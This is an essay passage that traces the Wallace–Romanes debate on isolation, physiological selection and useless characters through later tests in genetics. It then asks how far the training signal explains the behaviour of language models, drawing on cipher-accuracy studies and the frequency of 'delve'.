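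The Reverend John T. Gulick thought he had found this in Hawaii. His 1872 paper *On Diversity of Evolution under One Set of External Conditions* described the land snails of one mountain range on the island of Oahu. The range's forest, about forty miles long and five or six wide, contained about 175 snail species in 700 or 800 varieties. Many species occupied only a few square miles. The valleys on one side of the range had the same climate, much the same vegetation, and the same birds and insects, as far as Gulick could observe. Yet each had a somewhat different set of snails, and the nearest valleys had the most similar ones. Gulick pointed out that valleys ten miles apart differ no more in climate than valleys two miles apart, but that their snails have probably been separate for longer.

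He imagined how a new form might begin. A bird carries off a leaf with two snails on it and drops it a mile beyond the edge of their range. Their descendants number many thousands before any other snails arrive, and the few late arrivals cannot bring the population back to the old form.

Small groups matter here for a reason that Romanes explained in words. No two portions of a species have exactly the same average characters, and the smaller the portion, the more its average is likely to differ from that of the whole. In modern notation, suppose that a character has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in the species. The average of $n$ founders picked at random will then typically differ from the species' average by about

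$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With six founders this is about $0.41\,\sigma$, and with ten thousand it is $0.01\,\sigma$. Romanes similarly expected half a dozen castaways to diverge fairly soon, and a quarter of a large species to stay the same almost indefinitely.

The formula shows why isolated groups start out different but not why the difference should grow, which was Wallace's objection to isolation as a cause. Romanes relied on Joseph Delboeuf's mathematical law that a constant cause of variation, however slight, eventually transforms a type. But a difference between two averages is not a constant cause. Gulick had a better suggestion. He thought the snails had few competitors, so new variations often survived and each isolated group would keep accumulating its own. If snails also spread from valley to valley in small parties, each party would add a further difference, and the differences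 would increase along the range, as Gulick observed.

Wallace maintained that the snails' surroundings must differ in ways nobody had noticed. Romanes had compared Gulick's shells with a map of the district, and he found it incredible that the snails in each of some twenty neighbouring valleys should need their own shape and colour of shell. Gulick could not rule out every hidden difference. But on Wallace's view, the hidden differences would have to increase with distance, as the differences between the snails do, and isolation explains that pattern more simply.

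Romanes also reported evidence that he admitted counted directly against his opinion. A Dr Grabham told him of snails on the rocky islets near Madeira whose ancient, recent and living shells, all from one spot, showed no change. But Romanes added that there were at most half a dozen such cases, all in one genus.

### Infertility as a barrier

Many related species live on the same ground, with no ridge between them. In such places, Romanes argued, interbreeding would blend a new variety back into the parent stock. A second problem was that related wild species are usually somewhat infertile with one another, while domestic breeds that differ far more in appearance interbreed freely. In 1886 he proposed physiological selection as the answer to both problems. Romanes restated it the following January, in these steps:

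1. The reproductive system varies, as other parts of the body do. Some members of a species become wholly or partly infertile with the rest, but they stay fertile with one another.
2. Their offspring inherit the peculiarity, so the new group breeds apart even though it shares the ground with the parent stock.
3. The two groups then vary independently and come to differ in other ways, whether useful or not.
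4. A naturalist eventually finds two species that differ in many small characters and seldom or never interbreed.

His example was a change in flowering season. Plants that flower early can fertilise only one another, so the difference in timing separates them from the rest as effectively as "a thousand miles of ocean".

Wallace objected that the rare compatible individuals would hardly ever meet. A simple model shows the force of this. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of a population belongs to the new kind, that all the animals pair at random, and that mixed pairs have no young. An animal of the new kind then gets a compatible mate with probability $p$, and one of the old kind with probability $1-p$. In the next generation the new kind's share is

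$$p' = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

The new kind shrinks whenever it is in the minority. If it starts at 10 per cent, its share falls to about 1.2 per cent and then to less than 0.02 per cent. Even if a tenth of the old kind's young change into the new kind in every generation, the new kind's share settles at about 11.5 per cent. Wallace got a similar result in his own calculation in 1889. When the exceptional variety arose at a rate of 10 per cent each year, it barely rose above its starting point, and it could not last more than a few years without fresh supplies.

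Romanes had already answered in 1887 that new species also arise extremely rarely, so odds of thousands to one against it are no objection. This answer is weak, because after one lucky pairing the descendants still face much the same odds in each generation until they are numerous.

Romanes also denied ever making the process depend on chance meetings. A change of food or climate might affect many individuals in a district at once, giving them plenty of compatible mates. In *Mr. A. R. Wallace on Physiological Selection*, published in October 1890, he added that the objection hardly applies to plants. When a flower receives pollen from both its own kind and a related kind, its own kind's pollen often prevails.

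These answers work better for some barriers than for others. Wallace's arithmetic does not apply to early-flowering plants, because they breed only with one another. It does apply to animals that pair at random and then turn out to be infertile, unless the new kind is already in the majority locally. The mathematician Fletcher Moulton, whom Romanes consulted, objected that by the same arithmetic a rare plant could not survive beside a more common relative with which it was infertile, though many do. Such plants do exist, but differences in soil, season or insect visitors might protect them. Romanes thought the real difficulty was the opposite of Wallace's, because if whole districts could change so readily, there should be far more new species than there are.

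The dispute then became partly a quarrel about credit. In *Darwinism*, Wallace argued that partial infertility between two varieties helps them diverge when they also differ in other ways, and that its absence may be a usual reason why varieties fail to become species. Romanes complained that Wallace had attacked a caricature of physiological selection while adopting the actual theory. In *Mr. Wallace on Physiological Selection*, a letter to *Nature* that December, Romanes said that it made "no essential difference" how often infertility arose alone. Wallace replied that this completely reversed Romanes's earlier position.

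Romanes could show that his 1886 paper had allowed for infertility that followed other changes. But the theory gives much less support to the case against Wallace when infertility comes last, because selection may already have produced the differences between the two groups. When infertility comes first, the later differences need not be useful.

### The peacock's tail

Darwin had explained the ornaments of male birds by the preferences of females. Wallace objected that males can be more brightly coloured because they need less concealment, and that both colour and display may simply accompany vigour and excitement. He added that nobody had shown that displays affect the hens, and that nearly every male finds a mate anyway. He also thought it unlikely that all the females of a species, over a huge area and for thousands of generations, had shared one taste. Finally, he argued that natural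 selection would cancel the effect of the females' choice unless the most ornamented males were also the fittest in other respects.

*Mr. Wallace on Darwinism* answers Wallace with the example of the peacock. Vigour might make a colour brighter, but it does not explain why the colours form an elaborate pattern. The pattern appears only when the bird raises its tail, which it does in courtship and not in battle. The tail also takes a lot of resources to grow, is heavy to carry and hinders escape, so selection for survival should have reduced it. Romanes concluded that the ornament exists because of the relation between the sexes.

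These observations fit female choice well and make surplus vigour an unlikely explanation, but they are not direct evidence that peahens choose. Romanes sometimes assumed what he needed to show. He answered the objection that every male finds a mate by saying that ornaments and songs were themselves "witnesses" to sexual selection. He condemned the same kind of inference, from product to cause, when Wallace used it to infer hidden uses. He was more candid in the 1895 volume, where he admitted that Wallace's question about the females' constant taste was not easy to answer.

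Even if the hens do choose, the peacock's tail is not a useless character, because it helps the male reproduce. The tail supports Romanes on a different point by suggesting that a second process can establish a character that makes its owner less likely to survive.

### Romanes's favourite cause

Romanes always maintained that evidence should decide how many causes there are, but he came to rank isolation above the other principles. In the third volume, published in 1897, he placed it beside heredity and variation as the third pillar of evolution and wrote that natural selection "lies less deep". By isolation he meant anything that prevents part of a species from breeding with the rest. He counted natural selection as one form of it, because death stops the less fit from breeding with the fitter. He had for years attacked the phrase "the exclusive means of modification" when others applied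 it to selection, but his sixth general conclusion applies it to isolation.

Because Romanes counted selection as a form of isolation, his claim is nearly true by definition. Wallace had similarly protected his own thesis by stretching correlation to cover any feature of a vigorous animal. Romanes did at once correct "means" to "universal condition", which matters because a condition can allow a change without causing it. A fence between two flocks lets them become different, but he still thought that selection, climate and other causes produced the differences. The substantial part of his claim was that natural selection can transform a species but cannot split it in two while all its members interbreed.

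Romanes was least cautious about physiological selection, which he considered probably the most important form of isolation in the multiplication of species. In 1887 he applied it to the fossil snails of Steinheim, an ancient lake basin in Germany. New shell shapes had appeared there in bursts, blended with one another and replaced the older shape, but he saw no sign of crossing between new and old. The lake was too small for geographical barriers, and he could imagine no use for the new shapes. He declared that there was "only one conceivable answer": the new snails had been infertile with the old. Nobody could test this on fossils. Romanes had reached his own cause by eliminating the others he could think of, much as Wallace had reached natural selection.

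## How biology tested the two claims

Over the next century, biologists tested the causes that Wallace and Romanes had argued about and added genetic drift, which neither man had considered. The inherited effect of use and disuse was the first to fail.

### Tails, nerves and ovaries

In October 1887 August Weismann cut off the tails of twelve white mice and let them breed. He did the same to some of the young in each generation, until he had bred from five generations of tailless parents. By January 1889 they had produced 901 young. All had normal tails, none shorter than 10.5 millimetres, the lower limit for an ordinary newborn mouse.

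Weismann was answering stories in which a single injury to one parent appeared at once in the offspring. In one, a cow that had lost a horn bore a calf with a deformed one. In another, a cat that had lost its tail under a cartwheel produced tailless kittens. The 901 offspring with normal tails, whose parents had both lost theirs, are strong evidence against such inheritance. Weismann had also looked into some tailless kittens at Waldkirch, in the Black Forest, after a friend found one whose mother had a perfect tail. It turned out that a clergyman's English wife had once kept a tailless Manx tomcat there.

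Weismann conceded that the mice could not show that injuries are never inherited, because the effect might take a thousand generations to appear. Romanes objected instead that the experiment did not bear on anything in dispute, since Darwin had already accepted that docking the tails of dogs and horses has no inherited effect. This objection is fair for use and disuse, because losing a tail is nothing like exercising a muscle. But Weismann had chosen injuries because they were the only direct evidence anyone had offered, and nobody had ever observed the effects of exercise passing to offspring.

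The most serious evidence for acquired inheritance came from guinea pigs. The physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard bred thousands of them over thirty years and injured particular nerves in some. He reported that the young of the injured animals could have drooping eyelids, bulging eyes, decaying ears or missing toes, depending on which operation the parents had. Weismann suggested that microbes entering the wound might explain some cases of inherited epilepsy, but admitted that they could hardly explain defects as specific as these.

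Romanes repeated most of the operations. He lost two years because he did not know the exact spot in the brainstem to injure, and finally went to Paris to watch Brown-Séquard do it. He cut the sciatic nerve in six successive generations and never saw a young animal with a missing toe. Some young of parents with bulging eyes had prominent eyes themselves, but so did some guinea pigs in any large stock. The decaying ears came closest to supporting Brown-Séquard. Some of the young developed the condition, and Romanes could not give it to healthy animals by rubbing diseased tissue into scratches on their ears. But the damage was milder than in the parents and usually affected a different part of the ear.

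How much negative results like these show depends on how many animals were bred. Brown-Séquard had told Romanes that he saw the missing toes in only one or two per cent of cases. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no case in $n$ births is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5 per cent only after about 300 births. Romanes gave no count, and he thought he had bred too few animals to refute the claim. A few months after he died, the physiologist Leonard Hill reported two young guinea pigs with a drooping left eyelid. Hill had cut the nerve on that side in both of their parents. He added that only a very large series of such experiments could exclude every source of error.

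Romanes had thought of a better test, which was to transplant the ovaries of one breed into a female of another. The eggs would ripen inside a foreign body, and any influence of that body on the hereditary material would show in the young. He tried this for years in rabbits and dogs, but no graft took. In 1909 the American biologists William Castle and John Phillips succeeded with guinea pigs. They removed the ovaries of an albino female, gave her those of a young black one, and mated her with an albino male. Two albinos normally have only albino young, but all six of hers were dark, as if the black female had borne them.

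Romanes had predicted that a successful graft would certainly settle the question. That was too optimistic, because the experiment tested coat colour, which is not a product of use, over only one generation. But the result was what Weismann's theory required, and it counted against the view that the body continually sends hereditary particles to the eggs.

Romanes had also come across Mendelian inheritance without recognising it. To improve on Galton's test of pangenesis, he repeatedly refilled the veins of Himalayan rabbits, a white breed with dark ears and feet, with the blood of wild rabbits. The young showed no effect. He then dismissed the experiment when he learned that rabbit breeds do not produce intermediate young even in ordinary crosses, which he called an "unfortunate peculiarity". Gregor Mendel had explained similar results in peas in the 1860s, but few biologists paid attention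 until 1900. In Mendel's account, parents pass on discrete units, later named genes, which come through a cross unchanged even when one masks another.

Genetics showed that crossing breaks up combinations of genes but does not dilute a single gene, so a new variant can survive any amount of interbreeding. In 1908 G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg independently showed that gene frequencies stay constant in a large, randomly mating population unless something such as selection or mutation disturbs them. A useless character therefore does not have to be unstable, contrary to Wallace's claim. Nobody found a mechanism by which a blacksmith's exercise could produce a corresponding change in his reproductive cells.

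Organisms pass on some effects of their surroundings by routes other than the gene sequence. *Relative Frequency Controversies and the Growth of Biological Knowledge*, by the philosophers of biology Kovaka and Novick (2024), lists genetic and extra-genetic inheritance among the processes whose relative frequency biologists dispute. But many of the known inherited effects fade within a few generations, and none has led biologists to accept use and disuse again as a general cause of evolution.

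### Mates, barriers and reinforcement

Sexual selection fared much better. Wallace had complained that nobody had shown that displays affect females. In 1982 Malte Andersson published an experiment on long-tailed widowbirds in Kenya. He shortened some males' tails and glued the clippings onto the tails of others. The males with lengthened tails attracted the most new nests to their territories. Biologists still disagree about why females have such preferences. A showy male may have good genes, or he may simply match an arbitrary taste. Kovaka and Novick recount that another explanation entered the debate only in 1984, which is that females' senses were already tuned to such signals before the ornaments evolved. The experiment refutes Wallace's account of ornament but not his rule about utility, since an ornament that wins mates is useful.

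Biologists came to accept isolation so widely that they nearly abandoned the competing explanations. In 1963 the zoologist Ernst Mayr called geographic separation "the almost exclusive mode of speciation among animals", a view that supported Gulick and counted against Romanes's physiological selection. Models from the 1960s showed that sympatric speciation, in which a species splits without any physical barrier, could happen under narrow conditions, and models from the 1980s showed that it could happen under broader ones. Genetic comparisons have since identified real cases.

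In *Relative Significance Controversies in Evolutionary Biology*, the philosopher Deaven describes a likely case of a species dividing without a physical barrier, among the cichlid fish of Lake Victoria. Groups of fish apparently moved into different habitats within the lake, where selection favoured different colours and eyes, and they came to mate mostly within their own group. This supports Romanes's claim that such division is possible, but here selection started it, whereas he had proposed that infertility came first.

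Infertility does come first in many plants. An error in cell division can double a plant's chromosomes and immediately make it largely infertile with its parent species. Wallace's numerical objection to Romanes then applies, because most of the pollen that reaches the new plant comes from the parent species. The new plant can still reproduce if it fertilises itself or spreads by runners, as many plants do. Physiological selection therefore works quite well for plants, though Romanes did not know about chromosome doubling.

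Biology also supported Wallace on one point. He argued in 1889, against Darwin, that natural selection could strengthen a partial sterility that already existed. A version of this idea is now called reinforcement. Suppose that two varieties meet after a long separation and their hybrids are weak or infertile. An animal that mates with the other variety wastes much of its reproductive effort, so selection favours any inherited tendency to choose mates of its own kind. The barrier to interbreeding then grows stronger where the two varieties overlap.

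In 1989 Jerry Coyne and Allen Orr compared many pairs of fruit-fly species. Closely related species with overlapping ranges avoided mating with each other much more strongly than equally related species that lived apart, but the sterility of the hybrids showed no such difference. This is evidence that selection strengthens the avoidance of mating between species, but not that it strengthens hybrid sterility, which Wallace mainly had in mind. Another possible explanation is that overlapping varieties that mated freely merged, so nobody now counts them as two species.

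### How a useless character can spread

Genetic drift can spread a useless character through a whole species, which answers Wallace's challenge to name something that could. Chance differences in who reproduces change the frequency of a variant even when it has no advantage. Neither sexual selection nor isolation by itself answers the challenge.

Take a population of $N$ individuals that each carry two copies of a gene, so that there are $2N$ copies in all. Some copies leave several descendants in the next generation and others leave none. After enough generations, every copy in the population will descend from just one of the original $2N$. If no copy has an advantage, each is equally likely to be that one. A new mutation starts as a single copy, so its chance of becoming universal is

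$$\frac{1}{2N}$$

In a population of 10,000 this is one chance in 20,000. But a larger population also produces more mutations. If each copy undergoes neutral mutation at a rate $\mu$ per generation, there are $2N\mu$ new neutral mutations in every generation, and the number that will eventually become universal is

$$2N\mu \times \frac{1}{2N} = \mu$$

Neutral substitutions, in which one version of a gene replaces another that is just as good, accumulate at the same rate as neutral mutations arise in a single copy of the gene, whatever the population size. Substitutions that arise after two species have stopped interbreeding also stay within one species, as Wallace's challenge required.

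In 1968 the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most substitutions in genes and proteins had spread by chance. Under his neutral theory of molecular evolution, selection still explains adaptations such as eyes and wings. Kimura held that selection removes harmful mutations and that beneficial ones are rare, so most substitutions between species must be neutral.

This meets Wallace's demand for a possible process, but it goes only part of the way towards showing that visible specific characters are useless. Biologists first demonstrated neutral evolution in molecules, not in the visible characters that Victorian naturalists used to distinguish species. In a population of size $N$, drift prevails over selection only when a character's advantage or disadvantage is smaller than roughly $1/(4N)$. In a population of a million, a shade of fur would have to change its owner's expected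 number of offspring by less than about one part in four million. Drift is also slow. A neutral mutation that spreads to the whole population takes about $4N$ generations on average to do so. Both obstacles are much smaller in small populations, such as the groups of stray snails that Gulick imagined.

### The banded snails

The best-known test of an apparently useless visible trait also involved snails. *Cepaea nemoralis*, a common snail of European woods and hedges, has a yellow, pink or brown shell with up to five dark bands, and several types usually live side by side. Until the 1940s many biologists, including Mayr, thought these differences did not matter to the snail's survival.

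Around 1950 Arthur Cain and Philip Sheppard collected the snails from many sites near Oxford and found that the common types suited the habitat. Brown, pink and unbanded shells were more common on the leaf litter of beechwoods, while yellow and banded ones were more common in grass and hedgerows. Song thrushes smash the snails on stones to eat them and leave the broken shells behind. Cain and Sheppard compared these shells with the living snails nearby and found that the thrushes took disproportionately many of the types that stood out against the background. In one wood Sheppard also found that fewer of the snails they killed were yellow as spring went on and the ground turned green.

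Wallace had predicted discoveries of this kind, and the snails give reason to doubt Romanes's count of kangaroo markings. But they do not clearly support Wallace, because the bands differ between individuals of one species and his rule about specific characters does not cover them. Camouflage also leaves a good deal unexplained. In the 1960s Cain and John Currey found stretches of downland in southern England where one type of snail predominated over a large area, whatever the vegetation. Biologists have suggested that this is due to local climate, or to which snails happened to colonise each area first.

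### Estimating how much selection did

Cain and Sheppard had to find out how one character affected survival in the wild. In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman devised a test that can detect selection in a gene without any knowledge of what each change is for. The test relies on the difference between DNA changes that alter the gene's protein and changes at silent sites, which do not.

McDonald and Kreitman compared the gene *Adh*, which encodes an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, in three species of fruit fly. They separated fixed differences, in which all the flies of one species differ from those of another, from sites that varied within a species:

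| Kind of change | Fixed between species | Varying within a species |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-changing | 7 | 2 |
| Silent | 17 | 42 |

If all these changes were neutral, the ratio of protein-changing to silent changes should be about the same in both columns. Among the varying sites, the ratio is 2 to 42. At that ratio, 17 silent fixed differences should come with about 0.8 protein-changing ones, but there are 7. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time.

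The likely explanation is that some of the protein changes were beneficial. A beneficial mutation spreads quickly, so it adds to the fixed differences but spends little time as a variant within the species. Biologists later used the excess to estimate the share of protein-changing substitutions that selection had established:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{17 \times 2}{7 \times 42} \approx 0.88$$

On this estimate selection established about six of the seven, though the calculation cannot identify which six.

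The estimate is reliable only if the silent changes are neutral, few of the variants within species are slightly harmful, and selection against harmful mutations has been equally strong throughout. Slightly harmful variants would make the estimate too low, because they seldom become universal. If the flies' ancestors had once lived in a much smaller population, drift could have fixed some slightly harmful protein changes, and the calculation would count them as adaptive.

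Chen (2021) examined the last assumption in primates, birds, fruit flies and the plant *Arabidopsis*, and found that selection against harmful mutations rarely stays constant for long. Chen therefore thinks biologists have often mistaken changes in its strength for adaptation, and that the many published estimates of this kind need reassessment. The *Adh* figure is also fragile because the counts are small. With four varying protein-changing sites instead of two, it would fall to 0.77.

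### Changing environments

Jianzhi Zhang's group at the University of Michigan recently challenged the neutral theory. *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* (Zhang, 2025) used experiments in which biologists make many mutants of a gene and measure how well each one grows. The data included 21 yeast genes, and roughly 1 per cent of the protein-changing mutations were beneficial.

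Even a one per cent advantage makes a mutation much more likely to become universal than a neutral one. In a large population of $N$ individuals, a mutation with advantage $s$ has a chance of about $2s$, compared with $1/(2N)$ for a neutral mutation, which makes it $4Ns$ times as likely. With an advantage of one per cent in a population of 10,000, it is 400 times as likely. From the measured effects, Zhang calculated that about 99 per cent of substitutions should be beneficial and that protein-changing substitutions should accumulate far faster than silent ones. But when biologists compare species, they usually find that protein-changing substitutions accumulate more slowly.

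In Zhang's explanation, the environment changes before most beneficial mutations finish spreading. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage that starts at 0.1 per cent of the population reaches about 2 per cent after 300 generations. If conditions then change and the advantage becomes an equal disadvantage, the variant falls back to about 0.1 per cent after another 300 generations. Selection has acted throughout without producing a substitution. In Zhang's simulations, most mutations that become universal are neutral.

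The group tested the idea by growing yeast for about 800 generations in constant and in changing environments. They sequenced one clone from each population and classed a mutation as beneficial if the same gene had mutated in at least two of the 12 replicate populations. Beneficial mutations made up a smaller share of the total in the changing environments, as the model predicts. This shows that changing conditions can hold back beneficial mutations in a laboratory, but not how often they do so in nature.

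The journal published the reviewers' reports, which raise good objections. One reviewer pointed out that none of the 21 genes is essential to yeast's survival, and that beneficial mutations may be rarer in essential genes. Zhang replied that fewer than a fifth of yeast genes are essential, too few to overturn the result. Another reviewer noted that the laboratory conditions were very artificial. A third, Olivier Tenaillon, observed that the model depends on how fast the environment changes. If it changes slowly, beneficial mutations have time to spread completely, and if it changes very fast, their frequencies hardly move. He also doubted that the model applies as well to animals as to microbes, because an animal lives through many environments and a mutation's effect is already an average over them. Zhang's group thinks the model may matter even more for multicellular life. Neither side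 has the evidence to settle this yet.

The model also requires that mutations which help in one environment often do harm in another, and there is some evidence against this. *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations* (Sane, Miranda and Agashe, 2018) tested 80 single mutations in *E. coli* on different food sources. Only 11 per cent of them helped on one food and did harm on another, and among the beneficial mutations only about 4 per cent did. However, a change of food may be a milder test than the changes organisms meet in nature. *Beyond Fixation* describes a recent laboratory experiment in which populations switched to a different selection regime and gene frequencies across the genome reversed direction. The trade-offs that Zhang's model requires would explain this, though the populations may still have been adapting when the researchers measured them.

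Kimura's neutral theory contains a claim about which mutations arise and a claim about which ones end up separating species. Zhang rejects the first but largely keeps the second, so the university's press release, *A new theory of molecular evolution* (2025), exaggerated when it announced that the study had turned the neutral theory on its head. De Jong, van Oosterhout and colleagues complain that the coexistence of different versions of the theory has long hampered the debate, and this looks like another example. If Zhang is right, selection acts nearly as often as Wallace supposed, but most of the molecular differences between species are still useless.

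### How much of which traits

The disagreement has changed since the 1890s. In *Why Do Biologists Argue Like They Do?*, Beatty (1997) used the term "relative significance" for the issues that often arise when good evidence supports more than one theory of the same domain. The parties to such a dispute accept that each theory is true of something and argue about how much it explains. Kovaka and Novick describe a common path to this point. Biologists first argue about whether a second cause is possible, then about whether it operates in nature, and finally about how often it does. Kimura's arithmetic showed that a useless difference could spread through a species, and gene sequences then supplied real cases. Romanes was right that natural selection is not the sole cause of the differences between species, although he was wrong about use and disuse and had not thought of drift.

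Deaven argues that the question of how much each cause explains is incomplete until someone specifies a reference class, the set of cases that the answer is about. In the *Adh* data, for example, selection established about six of the seven protein-changing differences, or 88 per cent. But if we count all 24 fixed differences in the gene and treat the silent ones as neutral, its share is only about a quarter. A selectionist and a neutralist who each quoted one of these figures could believe that they disagreed about the flies when they had only used different reference classes.

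Deaven also distinguishes how often a cause operates from how strongly it acts when several operate together. Peahens' preferences may lengthen a peacock's tail while predators limit its length, and counting tails would not show which influence is stronger. Sometimes the contributions are hard to separate at all. Wagner, in *Neutralism and selectionism*, proposes that neutral mutations help make later adaptations possible. If a beneficial change works only because a neutral one came first, there is no obvious way to determine how much each contributed.

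Beatty doubted that such tallies are worth much, because they record accidents of evolutionary history and can change. Deaven answers that biologists can use a tally to judge what to expect in the next case. Kovaka and Novick put more weight on what researchers learn along the way about when each cause operates. Biologists have learned, for example, that drift can establish slightly harmful changes in small populations but very rarely in large ones. Kovaka and Novick add that such progress can make particular explanations less secure. A naturalist who once attributed an island's peculiar shells to selection now has to rule out drift.

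Nobody has a reliable count of how many of the characters that Wallace and Romanes argued about are useful. The McDonald–Kreitman test works because a gene contains silent changes that biologists can reasonably treat as neutral and compare with the rest. Biologists have no comparable set of kangaroo markings that everyone agrees are useless.

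## The case that the training signal explains trained behaviour

The training-signal view has an advantage that selectionism never had in biology. Engineers know what they trained a network to do because they chose the loss or reward, whereas Wallace had to guess what an antelope's white patch was for.

The strong form of the view is that everything a trained system does follows from the loss or reward and the data. Architecture, optimiser and starting weights then affect only how quickly and how closely the system fits them. The moderate form is that the signal is the best first explanation of any behaviour, and researchers should consider it before anything else. Wallace's thesis softened in a similar way, from a claim of necessity to a claim of probability.

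The simplest argument for both forms comes from adding up all the steps of gradient descent. After $T$ steps, the weights are

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Every change to the starting weights $\theta_0$ comes from the signal, with the small exception of weight decay, a common refinement that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A language model with random starting weights produces gibberish, so the signal explains why a trained model writes sentences at all.

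It doesn't follow that the signal explains which sentences the model writes. The starting weights are still in the formula, and in the two-weight network they affected the output on new inputs. A defender of the strong form needs evidence that this effect mostly disappears in real systems.

### Different architectures with similar results

James Betker (2023), in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, claimed that the dataset determines a model's behaviour and "nothing else" does. Betker had spent almost a year training generative models at OpenAI. Some of the image generators used convolutional networks, which pass small filters over a picture, and others used transformers, which relate all its patches to one another. With enough weights and enough training on the same data, both kinds produced the same images. Systems that build a picture piece by piece also produced the same images as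 systems that start from random noise and gradually refine it.

This is an experienced engineer's impression, not backed by published measurements. It also supports only part of the training-signal view. Systems that build a picture piece by piece are usually trained with a different loss from systems that refine noise, so if their images are the same, the data matters far more than the loss.

The architectures that engineers compare are not a random sample either. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) point out in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* that researchers keep the designs that worked and abandon the rest. A modern learning algorithm therefore contains information from both its training data and the field's past successes and failures. Two architectures that have survived this process may learn similar things even if most possible architectures would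 not.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed more broadly, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that several selective pressures push networks towards a shared statistical model of reality. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, their representations, the numbers that a network computes internally for each input, become more similar. Two networks have similar representations if they treat the same things as close together, for example by placing a cat nearer to a lynx than to a lorry.

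The vision models learned from pictures and the language models from text, so no particular dataset can explain the resemblance. The common cause would have to be the world that both kinds of data describe. A defender of the training signal can accept this and add that each loss rewarded its network for modelling that world.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as already overwhelming, but researchers disagree about what the networks are converging towards, and different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares models that read text only from left to right with models that read it in both directions. On one measure, this difference in architecture was a better predictor of the similarity between two models' middle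 layers than which company made them or where their training data came from. A second measure was inconclusive.

The first measure counts against the idea that data alone determines what a network learns, but it does not isolate the effect of architecture. Models that read from left to right usually learn by predicting the next word, and models that read in both directions usually learn by filling in blanks, so the two groups tend to differ in their loss function as well.

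### Predicting failures from next-word prediction

The view has better support from predictions about behaviour that researchers derived from the training signal and then tested. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what mistakes a system that learns mainly by predicting the next word of internet text would make on other tasks. They compared their method to adaptationist explanation in biology, and cited a well-known critique of adaptationism by Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin as a reason not to expect such explanations to cover everything.

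Their running example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers. A shift of 2 is no more complicated, but it is about 60 times rarer in internet text. Anyone who knows the rule can decode either, whatever the message says. McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would be less consistent in three ways:

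- They would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, because they had seen more examples.
- They would do better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text.
- They would sometimes do better when the input was probable text, but this effect would be weaker.

The second prediction comes from Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of an output satisfies

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

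The last factor is how probable the output is as text in general. If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong decoding and the last would make no difference. But suppose the model knows the cipher imperfectly, and the coded message fits the right decoding only nine times as well as one wrong decoding. If the two are equally probable as English, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the right one. If the wrong one is a hundred times as probable as English, the odds are 9 to 100, and the right one has a probability of only about 8 per cent.

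McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models of the time, on eleven tasks. They took ordinary sentences from a news site, made less probable versions by replacing some of the words, and made improbable ones by shuffling the result. GPT-4's accuracy included these contrasts:

| Task | What varied | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | Answer | 51% | 13% |
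| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common or rare version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Input | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 spelled 99.9 per cent of a thousand test words correctly, so ignorance of spelling was not the reason.

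These results are good evidence for the moderate form of the view. Thinking of GPT-4 simply as a system that could decode ciphers would give no reason to expect its accuracy to depend so much on what the message said. The results give less support to the strong form, because a perfect next-word predictor would have learned the cipher exactly and made none of these mistakes. The training signal explains which mistakes are likely, but an explanation of why the model makes any must include limits in the network, the data or the length of training. McCoy and colleagues themselves counted architecture as part of the problem a model has to solve, and they left fine-tuning for later work.

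*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had also trained by reward to reason step by step before answering. On the cipher, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task until the researchers made the problems harder. For example, when every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 sorted the list much more reliably in alphabetical order than in reverse. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but produced far more hidden reasoning when using the second letters.

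This was a less demanding test of the theory. McCoy and colleagues noted beforehand that training for reasoning might remove the old weaknesses, or that next-word prediction might preserve them. An explanation from training would have been compatible with either result, or a mixture. The figures are also old and don't show how accurate current models are.

### "Delve" and the goblins

Some habits of language models look as pointless as the shading on a kangaroo, and researchers have traced a few of them to training. One is the frequent use of "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason, and kept the 21 that ChatGPT also used more than human authors did. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

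They then considered possible causes:

- The initial training data was an unlikely source, because the words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing. Nor were they especially common in any variety of English that Juzek and Ward checked. But OpenAI had not disclosed the actual training data.
- Architecture seemed unlikely to be the main cause. Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Llama 2, a model from Meta, that shared an architecture but differed in fine-tuning. Only the fine-tuned version found ChatGPT's abstracts more predictable than human ones.
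- Human feedback, meaning fine-tuning on people's ratings, was the most promising candidate. But when the researchers asked people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words, the result was inconclusive. Participants seemed to dislike abstracts that opened with "delve", perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

The comparison of the two Llama models shows that this architecture does not produce the preference by itself, but it leaves open whether a different architecture would have acquired it from the same feedback.

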